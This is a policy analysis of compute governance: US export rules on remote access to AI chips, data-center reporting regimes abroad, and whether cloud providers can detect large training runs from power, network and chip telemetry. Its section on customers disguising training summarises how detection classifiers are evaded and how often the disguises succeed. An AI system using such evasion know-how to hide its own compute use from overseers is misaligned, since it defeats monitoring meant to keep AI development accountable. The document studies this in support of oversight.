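Since the report is a condition of the exemption, a supplier presumably has to file it before relying on the exemption. Katten also found that the exemption seems to contradict the rule's preamble, which says that data centers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

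### Rentals inside the United States, and the question of authority

The National Law Review's lawyers conclude from the rule's definitions that the data-center control applies if a Shanghai company rents 5,000 H100s in Frankfurt, but not if it rents them in Virginia. The rule restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips still in Virginia have not been exported.

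The January 2024 draft would have filled much of this gap. BIS may worry less about domestic rentals because American authorities can reach the provider more easily, but those authorities still need someone to alert them to a rental worth examining.

The other dispute is whether Congress has given BIS the power to do all this. BIS can argue that it is still regulating chips, since export controls have long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods. But BIS advised for years that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, and finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

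As of November 18, 2026, the bill had not become law. If it does not pass before Congress's two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, it must start again. BIS probably has a stronger legal case for regulating the export of a new chip than for regulating a foreign operator's decision to change who can log in to an old one. If a court rejected only the rules on later changes of use, chip sellers would still have to check their customers, but BIS would lose much of its continuing control over installed chips.

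The rule is already in force, and BIS will accept comments on it until January 19, 2027. WilmerHale sees signs of disagreement inside the government too, because BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Ten months earlier, in January 2026, BIS had made it easier to sell some chips directly to China, under a rule that also used customer checks. BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, but its much faster successor, the B200, is not.

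Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) notice, the company that receives the chips must carry out "rigorous" customer checks to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the exporter's application must include, among other things, the number of units shipped to American customers and a description of the measures against unauthorized remote access. BIS therefore learns in advance how a Chinese data center plans to screen its users, but it does not get regular reports of who those users are or how much computing power each one receives.

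The January rule relies heavily on the buyer. In November, BIS could at least pressure a Malaysian data center by making its suppliers responsible for getting answers. The operator of a Chinese data center that has already received its chips may have other loyalties, and BIS may find it hard to inspect the operator's records. BIS can still refuse the exporter's next license, but that is a weak substitute for seeing the data center's logs.

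### Malaysia's planned disclosures and Singapore's tracking

In the week before BIS released its November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The American rules do not require data centers to report either one.

Chip import and power figures could be more useful together than alone. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 chips would need around 12 or 13 megawatts before cooling. If a site had imported that many but drew only 3 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else, and an inspector could start there. But power use does not show who the customers are, and a site with a lot of other equipment would be harder to interpret. The disclosures would also need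 to cover the same site and period.

After the American rule came out, the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysian operators should comply with it. He also said it was unclear how the rule would affect individual firms' financing, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The rule matters to Malaysia because the country has had nearly $100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021.

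Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the government tracks the use and deployment of advanced chips in the country and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in data centers. He offered to facilitate American checks. Previous checks include one at the data center company Megaspeed in June 2025. If the tracking is as complete as Wong claims, Singapore knows considerably more than BIS will learn from monthly shipment reports.

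Singapore also shows why sales figures are a poor guide to where chips are. It accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics that Head Topics cites. Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. The new American report must identify the final destination and end user, which makes it more useful than an invoice address.

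### Energy and security rules in the EU, the UK and China

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report once a year on matters such as energy consumption, water use, waste heat and server capacity. That is enough power for roughly 400 H100s with their servers, so the threshold would cover quite small AI sites. Operators report totals for each site and do not have to name customers or say how many accelerator-hours each customer used.

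British rules are also aimed at other problems. Large companies have to publish their annual energy use, but generally for the company as a whole, which gives little information about any one data center. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, sets out security duties for larger data centers, including reporting serious incidents, but a customer routinely training a very large model does not count as an incident.

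China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and security services. The logs might help an investigator trace a customer, but keeping them is different from regularly reporting accelerator use. The industry ministry publishes national totals for computing power, so it presumably gets capacity figures from operators or local governments.

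### Do any of the rules measure use over time?

The table lists the main reporting rules and the two US license procedures, through which BIS also gets information. US export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Frequency | Content | Retention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shipment report, November 2026 | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Advanced chips for US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Monthly | Parties and parents, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity, date | Generally five years | BIS |
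| US recommender report, November 2026 | Supplier | Use of the exemption for recommender systems | Presumably before first use of the exemption | Customer, aggregate TPP, checks performed | Generally five years | BIS |
| US data-center license, November 2026 | Exporter, or operator after a change of use | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for companies from listed countries | Before the transaction or change of use | License application; records of customer checks | Generally five years | BIS; sellers also see data centers' checks |
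| US license for sales to China, January 2026 | Exporter | Eligible chips for China or Macau | With each application | US sales, share going to China, customer checks, security | Generally five years | BIS |
| Malaysian disclosures, planned | Data centers | Open | Open | GPU imports, power use | Open | Open |
| EU energy report | Data-center operators | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Yearly | Energy, water, waste heat, server capacity | Entries go into an EU database | EU and national authorities; published totals |

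None of these rules requires a provider to report how many accelerator-hours a customer used. The EU report gives energy use over a year, and Malaysia's may give power use over some period, but both cover the site rather than the customer. The EU's AI Act uses a cumulative measure, but developers submit the notices.

The American threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the computing capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the customer rents it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s in Thailand for a year stays below the threshold and gets about 6.1 million accelerator-hours. If it rents 800 for a single day, it exceeds the threshold but gets only 19,200 accelerator-hours. The company could therefore do over 300 times as much computing without a license by renting fewer chips for longer.

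BIS can attach reporting conditions to the licenses it grants, so it could use them to collect usage data. For example, it might require a data center licensed to serve a Chinese company to report that customer's accelerator-hours every month. BIS would then get usage reports on a small group of customers without a new rule for the whole industry. Its decisions on the first applications should make it clearer whether it will do this. Existing operators need their applications approved by February 17, 2027.

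## What can a cloud provider see without reading its customers' data?

A data center operator that had to report a licensed customer's accelerator-hours every month could take the figure from its billing system, without knowing what the customer ran. If BIS also wanted to know whether the customer was training a model, the operator would have to infer that from measurements such as power draw and network traffic. Neither requires reading the customer's code or data, but the billing figure would be much more reliable than the inference.

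### What providers record

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller Lambda Labs, and interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. They describe several layers of information, here roughly in order of how closely each one describes the customer's work:

- Account records give names, payment details, internet addresses and times of access.
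- Allocation records show which chips a customer had, how many, how a network connected them, and for how long.
- Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes bill for it.
- They monitor power draw and traffic between servers to keep the equipment healthy.
- Some providers also collect chip activity, such as how busy the cores are and how fast data moves to and from memory.
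- Detailed performance counters can show how many operations a chip did at each numerical precision. Providers rarely collect these for individual customers.
- Code, training data and model settings belong to the customer, and providers can't normally inspect or keep them.

Providers' terms generally let them look at customer data only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and bills use, and Heim and colleagues are inconsistent about whether all providers collect power and network data or only some. A government would need to ask each provider which measurements it has before requiring them in a report.

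Chip activity is useful even if nobody tries to work out what the job is, because a provider that measures core activity can convert accelerator-hours to FLOP without assuming a utilization rate. Power draw is a poorer substitute because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work a chip does.

### Which providers have which records?

Heim and colleagues mostly discuss virtual machines and bare-metal servers. The other rows of this table follow from who owns the equipment and who runs the software on it.

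| Provider | Customer and chip-hours | Power and network traffic | Chip activity | Kind of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed AI service | Yes | Yes, if it runs its own hardware | Yes, if it runs its own hardware | Usually known |
| Virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Often | Needs inference |
| Bare-metal servers | Yes | Yes | Difficult | Needs inference, with less data |
| Reseller | Yes, for its own customers | Usually only the upstream provider | Depends on who manages the servers | Often unknown |
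| Colocation operator | Tenant, but not chip-hours | Power; traffic only if it runs the network | No | At most a guess from power |

The provider of a managed AI service runs the training or serving software for the customer. If a customer requests fine-tuning, the provider knows the job is training, and normally knows the model's size and the amount of data. It could therefore estimate FLOP from the model's architecture, which other providers usually can't do.

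In a virtual machine, the customer runs its own operating system on top of the provider's software, which divides up the hardware. The provider's software can often measure activity, but providers commonly hand a whole GPU over to the customer's operating system, and the program that reads the chip's counters then runs there.

A bare-metal customer runs all the software on the server, and Heim and colleagues rate chip activity as difficult to collect in this case. The provider still controls the network, however, and can learn engineering details from it that a laboratory might prefer to keep secret. *LLMPrism* (2025) presents a tool for diagnosing slow training jobs on a commercial platform. Using only network flows, the tool identified individual jobs, how each one divided its work among the chips, and the timeline of the run. It was built for a platform that trains language models, so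 this result doesn't show that network flows can separate training from inference.

Resale splits the records between companies. The upstream provider can see that 5,000 chips are in use but may know only the reseller's name, while the reseller knows the customer but may have no access to the hardware. A useful report needs information from both companies, which is why the January 2024 draft made resellers report through their American providers.

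A colocation operator has the least to report. It knows how much space and power a tenant uses, and perhaps what equipment the tenant brought in. A government that wants to know how many accelerator-hours were used has to ask the tenant.

### What does confidential computing hide?

A provider that controls a server could normally read the server's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping code and data in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the provider's software can't read. Nvidia's H100 and some Intel and AMD processors have this feature, and Heim and colleagues found that providers were increasingly offering it. Customers may eventually use it to prove facts about a job without revealing the rest.

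When a customer uses confidential computing, the provider still knows that the customer has, for example, 10,000 H100s for three weeks. It can also measure how much power they draw, and how much data moves between servers and when, even if it can't read that data. It might lose some detailed chip counters, since a manufacturer may turn them off in this mode to prevent leaks. Confidential computing therefore barely affects a report on accelerator-hours, but it may make the kind of job harder to infer.

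The measurements that remain can also be sensitive. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks in which researchers used indirect signals from hardware to recover a neural network's design and weights, or to reconstruct users' text. Those attacks needed far more detail than a usage report would contain, but the raw, second-by-second readings a provider might store are more revealing than an electricity bill.

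### Heim and colleagues' process for classifying jobs

For the few customers who rent enough hardware to train a leading model, Heim and colleagues suggest four steps:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train such a model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, since providers tend to specialise.
2. It collects power, network and chip readings from known jobs on each configuration. It can run the jobs itself or simulate them, and providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
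3. It sets rules for recognising each kind of job, or trains a machine-learning classifier to do so, and tests them on the collected data.
4. When a customer wants to use one of the listed configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. It then compares the answer with the readings, and investigates further if the classifier is unsure.

Suppose a customer says that 20,000 chips are running a public chatbot. Heim and colleagues expect chip activity during inference to vary with demand, and a public chatbot also has to exchange data with its users. If the chips are instead busy at a constant level for weeks, send each other a lot of data in regular patterns and exchange little with the internet, the customer is more likely to be training a model.

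The second step may be the hardest. Very few customers run jobs on tens of thousands of chips, so a provider will have few real examples, and creating its own would be expensive. Developers also keep changing their algorithms and hardware, so the provider would have to repeat the work. Asking the customer first helps, because checking a specific claim is easier than identifying an unknown job.

### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

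*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier could tell which neural network a job was using. Heim and colleagues cited the paper for a different claim, that classifiers had reached 95 percent accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads". Ansari took the figure from them and described it as accuracy "in identifying AI training across ten different model architectures".

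The data came from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing center. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on a cluster with Nvidia V100 GPUs. The jobs covered ten families of neural networks for images, language and graphs, divided into 26 classes. They recorded seven readings from each GPU: how busy the chip and its memory were, free and used memory, two temperatures, and power draw. The readings did not include network traffic, which Ansari lists as one of the signals behind the 95 percent figure.

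Tang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of the 26 classes a job belonged to from about a minute of readings. The best accuracy was 93 percent when the minute came from the middle of the job and 83 percent when it came from the start. They suggest that the start is harder to classify because jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network. Weiss and colleagues raised the accuracy to just over 95 percent by summarising the readings from each entire job, but a provider could do that only after the job had finished, which would be too late for a warning.

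Tang and colleagues describe all the labelled jobs as AI training, so a program that answered "AI training" for every job would have scored 100 percent on Ansari's question. The experiment did not measure how often a classifier would mistake inference, or a climate simulation, for training.

The 95 percent may be too high even for the question Weiss and colleagues did ask. Some jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 sets of readings. Weiss and colleagues randomly split these sets into training and test groups, and they don't mention keeping sets from the same job together. If very similar readings from one job ended up in both groups, the test was easier than it should have been. They also report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear which networks the classifier confused.

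Heim and colleagues had reservations about applying the result to large AI jobs. The data came from fairly standardised jobs run on a few hardware configurations. They also thought that a 5 percent error rate might be far too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Experiments that do separate training from inference

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes a more relevant experiment, which took readings every second from nine of the counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. It covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The GPU was training a model in 867 runs, running a finished one in 352, and doing something else, such as mining cryptocurrency or sitting idle, in 185.

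The classifier could tell with 98.2 percent accuracy whether a GPU was training, using 30 seconds of readings. It missed about 1 percent of the training samples and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the others. If few customers are training, most alerts could still be wrong. Suppose a provider checks one sample from each of 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are training. It would flag nearly all of those 20 and about 30 of the other 980.

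Watching for longer and comparing many chips should reduce the classifier's errors, but only if the errors are fairly random. An inference customer with unusual software, for example, might look like a training customer all week. A provider can also require stronger evidence before labeling a workload as training, but it would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer catching every run, and providers to prefer not flagging legitimate customers.

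One reason to expect these results to hold up reasonably well is that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it alone, because the model must also work backwards to calculate how its weights should change. The classifier also stayed more than 99 percent accurate on each GPU model when Rahman and Tajdari trained it only on the other eight, although it had probably seen many of the same programs running on those.

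The largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, thousands of times fewer than a leading training run uses. Detection may still work at that scale, since Rahman and Tajdari found jobs on several GPUs harder to hide than jobs on one. They also cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. But the experiments did not measure error rates on a cluster of the size that reporting rules are meant to cover.

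### Can the provider trust the readings?

Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on genuine counter readings. They consider a cloud customer who can't change the provider's underlying software, and a data-center operator who controls everything on the machine. For the operator, they assume that special hardware protects the counters, because otherwise the operator could send false readings. A bare-metal customer is closer to the operator than to an ordinary cloud customer, because a bare-metal customer runs the operating system.

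*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that classifiers could also use measurements from network switches, which a cloud provider normally controls even when it rents out bare-metal servers. Another option is to measure power from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference.

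A provider could install such probes on its own servers, but putting one on each of 50,000 chips would be a big project. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one physical chip, so the same classifier might not work on others.

A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) rely on the chips in a large training run working in step. The chips calculate, exchange results and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts when some chips slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

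However, they simulated all of their data. They also gave the main job 90 percent of the computing power behind the meter, which suits a site built for one AI company better than a cloud data center with hundreds of customers. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and batteries or other devices that smooth out a site's power demand might hide a real run.

This approach is relevant to colocation, where power may be the only thing the operator can measure. But it needs at least two readings a second, so a meter that records an average every 15 minutes would be useless, even though it's adequate for billing.

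### Reinforcement learning

Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale inference and pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. They did not say the same of the later stages, in which developers refine a model. Those stages used to need relatively little compute, but reinforcement learning has greatly increased the amount they need.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. Producing the attempts is inference. If 8,000 chips do this while another 2,000 update the model, a classifier applied to each chip separately will correctly label 80 percent of the cluster as inference, but it will not show that those chips are part of a training job. To see the connection, the provider would have to look at the traffic between the two groups, including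 the regular transfers of updated weights.

None of these experiments covered reinforcement learning on a large cluster. The closest evidence comes from runs in which Rahman and Tajdari deliberately mixed training with inference. A classifier that had learned only from ordinary jobs recognised 52 to 60 percent of these runs. After learning from other kinds of disguised jobs, it recognised 87 to 100 percent.

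An honest developer doing reinforcement learning could easily produce similar readings. If a customer declares "training" and the classifier detects mostly inference, the provider should ask for an explanation before suspecting deception. A report of total accelerator-hours avoids the problem, because it counts all 10,000 chips regardless of what each one is doing.

### Jobs spread over several sites

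Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy for one provider to notice a training run spread across its own data centers, since it has the records for all of them. When a customer splits a run among several providers, each sees only its own part. Rahman and Tajdari note that one proposal for catching split runs relies on each provider being able to recognize training on its own machines.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run across providers is less of a threat than it seems. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer training the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each, and few companies can supply clusters that large. This argument is convincing for a run at ten times the threshold, but a run at twice the threshold would need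 only three providers.

It's also unclear how well a classifier would recognise one part of such a run. Links between distant sites are slower than those inside a building, so developers may have the sites exchange results less often. Kimpson and colleagues' method could still work if each site keeps its own regular rhythm, but they simulated only a single facility.

### Customers who disguise their work

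In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. Over five rounds, they devised ways to make training look like something else and then retrained the classifier to recognise them, testing 20 families of disguise in all. When the evader had no access to the classifier, it was right 95 percent of the time on average against a kind of disguise it had not seen before. When the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

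Providers therefore have good reason to keep their classifiers secret and update them often. But secrecy would make it harder for a wrongly flagged customer to challenge the result.

Disguising training also slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If large runs slowed by as much, a 90-day run would take 125 to 290 days. Their improved classifier still detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule designed for it.

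Kimpson and colleagues found only one strategy that could often hide training from their building-level detection method. It concealed up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 percent of training runs. In small-scale training, the strategy required roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic. It calls many methods based on power draw or network use "easily spoofable" by a well-resourced opponent, whose training might be only 20 percent slower as a result. The 2026 experiments suggest that disguising training usually slows it by more than that, but the researchers could test only the disguises they thought of, mostly on a small scale. An opponent with a large budget would probably find better ones.

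If concealing a training run would take twice as many chips, a company will usually find it cheaper to report the run, but a government with a secret program might well pay for the extra chips.

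## How detailed should a report be, and what should trigger it?

A cloud provider knows more about how many chips a customer rented than about what the customer did with them. More detailed reports are therefore harder to interpret, and they are also more sensitive. A government can choose from roughly four levels of detail: capacity by site, accelerator-hours by customer, notices about suspicious workloads, and continuous readings from every chip. It must also decide how much capacity or use should trigger a report, which raises an older dispute about whether compute is a good measure of risk.

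### Capacity by site

The least detailed report lists the number and type of chips in each data center. This is enough for a ministry that wants to know how much computing power the country has and where it is. It also limits how much computation anyone could do at each site. A site with 20,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilization, so a regulator looking for places where someone could train a very large model would start there and could ignore a site with 200.

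If a report gave only a site's capacity, say 20,000 chips, the regulator could not tell whether one developer had them all or 500 customers had 40 each, or whether the chips were busy. When hundreds of customers share a site, its capacity reveals almost nothing about any of them. But when a company has built the site for a single AI developer, the site's capacity is also the developer's, so a competitor could use the figure to guess how large a model the developer can train.

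### Accelerator-hours by customer

A government can use a report on each large customer to get warning of big training runs and to check whether a foreign company has exceeded a cap. But the customer's total accelerator-hours alone aren't quite enough. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for a year and one that rents 12,000 for a month both use about 8.8 million accelerator-hours, but only the second could finish a large training run within the month. A useful report would therefore also give the chip type and the largest number of connected chips the customer had at one time.

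Reports at this level don't show the purpose of the work or what the customer rents from other providers. They do show the scale and timing of a company's projects. If a laboratory's use jumps from 2 million hours a month to 15 million, it has probably started a big training run or launched a popular product. The reports don't reveal how the model works or what data went into it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists as one of the main advantages of measuring compute that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's architecture or training data.

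### Flagged workloads

To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending figures on every large customer. This would suit a law that requires developers to declare large training runs, since the provider could look for undeclared runs. Without such a law, it is unclear what the provider would look for, because training a large model is not in itself an offense.

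This level of reporting reveals the least about customers overall, because most would never appear in a government file. The few who did would appear as suspects, so it would do the most damage to any customer a classifier flagged by mistake.

It also gives the government little basis for telling whether an absence of reports means that nobody is breaking the rules or that the provider's classifier is bad. A provider may hesitate to report a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars, while one that fears a fine for failing to report may report everybody. The government can rely less on providers' judgment by asking the questions itself. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit: if there is credible evidence that someone has trained an advanced model without declaring it, the regulator asks providers to check.

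### Continuous data by chip

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine readings a second from each GPU, or about 78 billion a day for 100,000 GPUs. A government would want to receive all these readings only if it trusted neither the customer nor the provider to interpret them. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would restrict training above certain thresholds while allowing inference. Inspectors under such an agreement would need to distinguish training from inference on every monitored machine.

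Raw data have one advantage over a provider's flags, which is that the government can search old readings for methods of disguising training that researchers discover later. But more data are not necessarily more trustworthy, since an operator can fake a chip's readings or, as Gargiulo and Kulp warn, replay old ones. Even complete and accurate readings would not show whether the model was dangerous.

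This level reveals far more about the customer than the others do. One reading a second is much coarser than the signals researchers have used to recover a neural network's design, but a continuous record would still show when each training run started, how often it crashed, and roughly how efficient the developer's software was, all of which competitors would like to know.

### How much detail is enough?

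Egan and Heim argue that a scheme covering the compute behind every AI model would collect too much information to be useful and would burden industry. The same argument applies to the detail in each report. Officials need staff and software to interpret chip readings, and hackers could steal any readings the government holds. Simple figures also stay meaningful for longer. A new training method may change the pattern of activity on a chip and confuse a classifier, but it doesn't change what a billed accelerator-hour measures.

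The case for more detail is that customers doing very different things can use the same total number of accelerator-hours. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that AI systems use about four times as much compute for inference as for training. If a company with that ratio stopped training altogether, its accelerator-hours would fall by only a fifth. If it doubled its training, they would rise by a fifth, but more people using its chatbot could just as easily cause that increase. Customer totals would therefore be poor evidence of whether anyone was complying with an agreement to pause large training runs.

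For agreements that treat training and inference differently, this is a convincing reason to collect more than totals. It is much weaker for export caps, where the government wants to limit the total, or for an early warning, where a regulator can phone the customer and ask. Heim and colleagues would use spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. A government could similarly receive accelerator-hours for all customers above a threshold and ask for more only when those figures don't fit the customer's explanation. The provider would need to keep the details in case the government asked for them.

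### What the thresholds mean in chips

A trigger can be based on capacity, which is the computing power a customer has at one time, or on cumulative use, which is the total computing it has done. The table converts the main thresholds into H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at about 989 trillion FLOP per second and, for cumulative use, 40 percent utilization.

| Threshold | Type | Equivalent in H100s |
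|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (US data-center rule) | Capacity | 758 chips |
| 10^20 operations per second (Executive Order 14110) | Capacity | About 100,000 chips |
| 10^23 FLOP (Executive Order 14110, biological models) | Cumulative | 70,000 hours, or 100 chips for 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | Cumulative | 7 million hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (Executive Order 14110) | Cumulative | 70 million hours, or 100,000 chips for 29 days |

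The two capacity thresholds are far apart. A customer with 758 H100s could reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, by which time its chips would be obsolete. A cluster at the executive order's threshold could reach 10^26 in about a month. The difference makes sense because the data-center rule targets even fairly modest rentals, while the executive order targeted the largest models in the world.

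The choice of unit matters too. With 8-bit arithmetic, about 50,000 H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second. A company with 70,000 H100s would therefore exceed that threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit. TPP avoids this problem by adjusting for precision. Under the definition in National Law Review, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832 at either precision.

### Capacity or cumulative use?

A provider knows a customer's capacity as soon as it allocates the chips, so a capacity trigger can produce a report before any work begins. Nobody has to assume a utilization rate. The drawback, as with the US data-center rule, is that a capacity trigger doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the chips.

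Cumulative use is closer to what a regulator wants to know about a training run, but the count needs a starting date. If it never resets, every long-term customer will eventually have to be reported. Even with a 12-month window, a company that runs a chatbot on about 8,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP without training anything. Regulators would have to accept reports on large inference customers or let those customers explain their usage.

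A cumulative trigger may also give warning only when the training run is nearly over. Egan and Heim propose that providers track use continuously and begin their checks before a customer reaches the threshold. They note that contracts often specify the total compute in advance. The EU study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* similarly proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training.

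Providers could therefore count bookings as well as use. A customer that signs a contract for 25,000 H100s for 120 days has booked 72 million H100-hours, and the provider could report this on the day of signing. For customers that rent chips by the hour without a long-term contract, the provider would keep a running total of the hours used. This combines most of the early warning of a capacity trigger with the relevance of a cumulative one, though some customers will book chips they never use.

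### The same bill on both sides of the line

Egan and Heim say that a provider can easily work out a customer's total FLOP from the chip-hours it bills. This is true if a rough figure is enough. Suppose a customer is billed for 70 million H100-hours. At 16-bit precision, the customer performed about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP if utilization was 30 percent, and about 1.25 × 10^26 if it was 50 percent. The customer would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at about 40 percent utilization, so the bill alone doesn't show whether it did.

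Numerical precision can make an even bigger difference. If the customer used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, even 30 percent utilization would give about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Many runs mix precisions, and the provider usually doesn't know the mix. It may be able to measure how busy the chips were, but Heim and colleagues note that even a measured count of operations is only an upper bound for a particular job, since some of the operations may belong to other work.

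The same problem can go unnoticed in published estimates. Heim and Koessler estimate that training with 10^26 operations costs $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million H100-hours, which would be enough only at 72 percent utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, or 36 percent with 8-bit. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, the cost would be about $126 million.

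Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method of measurement matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap between 30 and 50 percent utilization equals only about four and a half months of growth. This is a good argument if the threshold only determines who is questioned further, but it is weaker if a provider can be fined for failing to report a customer at 1.02 × 10^26.

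A better solution is to base the threshold on the accelerator-hours that appear on the bill, with each chip's hours multiplied by its TPP. Unweighted hours would not work for long because newer chips are faster. By National Law Review's figures, Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so 70 million H100-hours would count the same as about 31 million B200-hours. A provider could tell whether a report was due without knowing the utilization rate, and could still include an estimate of total FLOP in the report, along with the assumptions behind it. The rule would be slightly unfair to customers who use their chips inefficiently, since they would reach the threshold after doing less computation.

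### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Precise reports of compute are of little use if compute has little to do with danger. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They reason that more compute usually reduces a model's errors in predicting its training data or similar data, that fewer errors usually mean a more capable model, and that a more capable model can usually do more harm. Each step has exceptions, and the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

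The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, goes further and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

One reason it changes is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The figure would be about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast end.

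These figures are extrapolations. Ho and colleagues used data that ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, not how well they could help someone attack a power grid. But even the slow estimate implies a sixfold change in three years, so a fixed threshold will soon correspond to a very different kind of model.

Refining a model after its main training can also improve it as much as five to 20 times more training compute would, according to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler. Ansari adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, and that a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. A company that starts from someone else's model may therefore end up with a very capable one without renting much hardware.

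### Compute spent after training

A model can also improve its answers by using more compute at inference, for instance by reasoning for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that existing thresholds do not account for this at all. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more compute at inference. The hundredfold gap is an illustration, not an experimental result, and is unlikely to hold for every kind of task.

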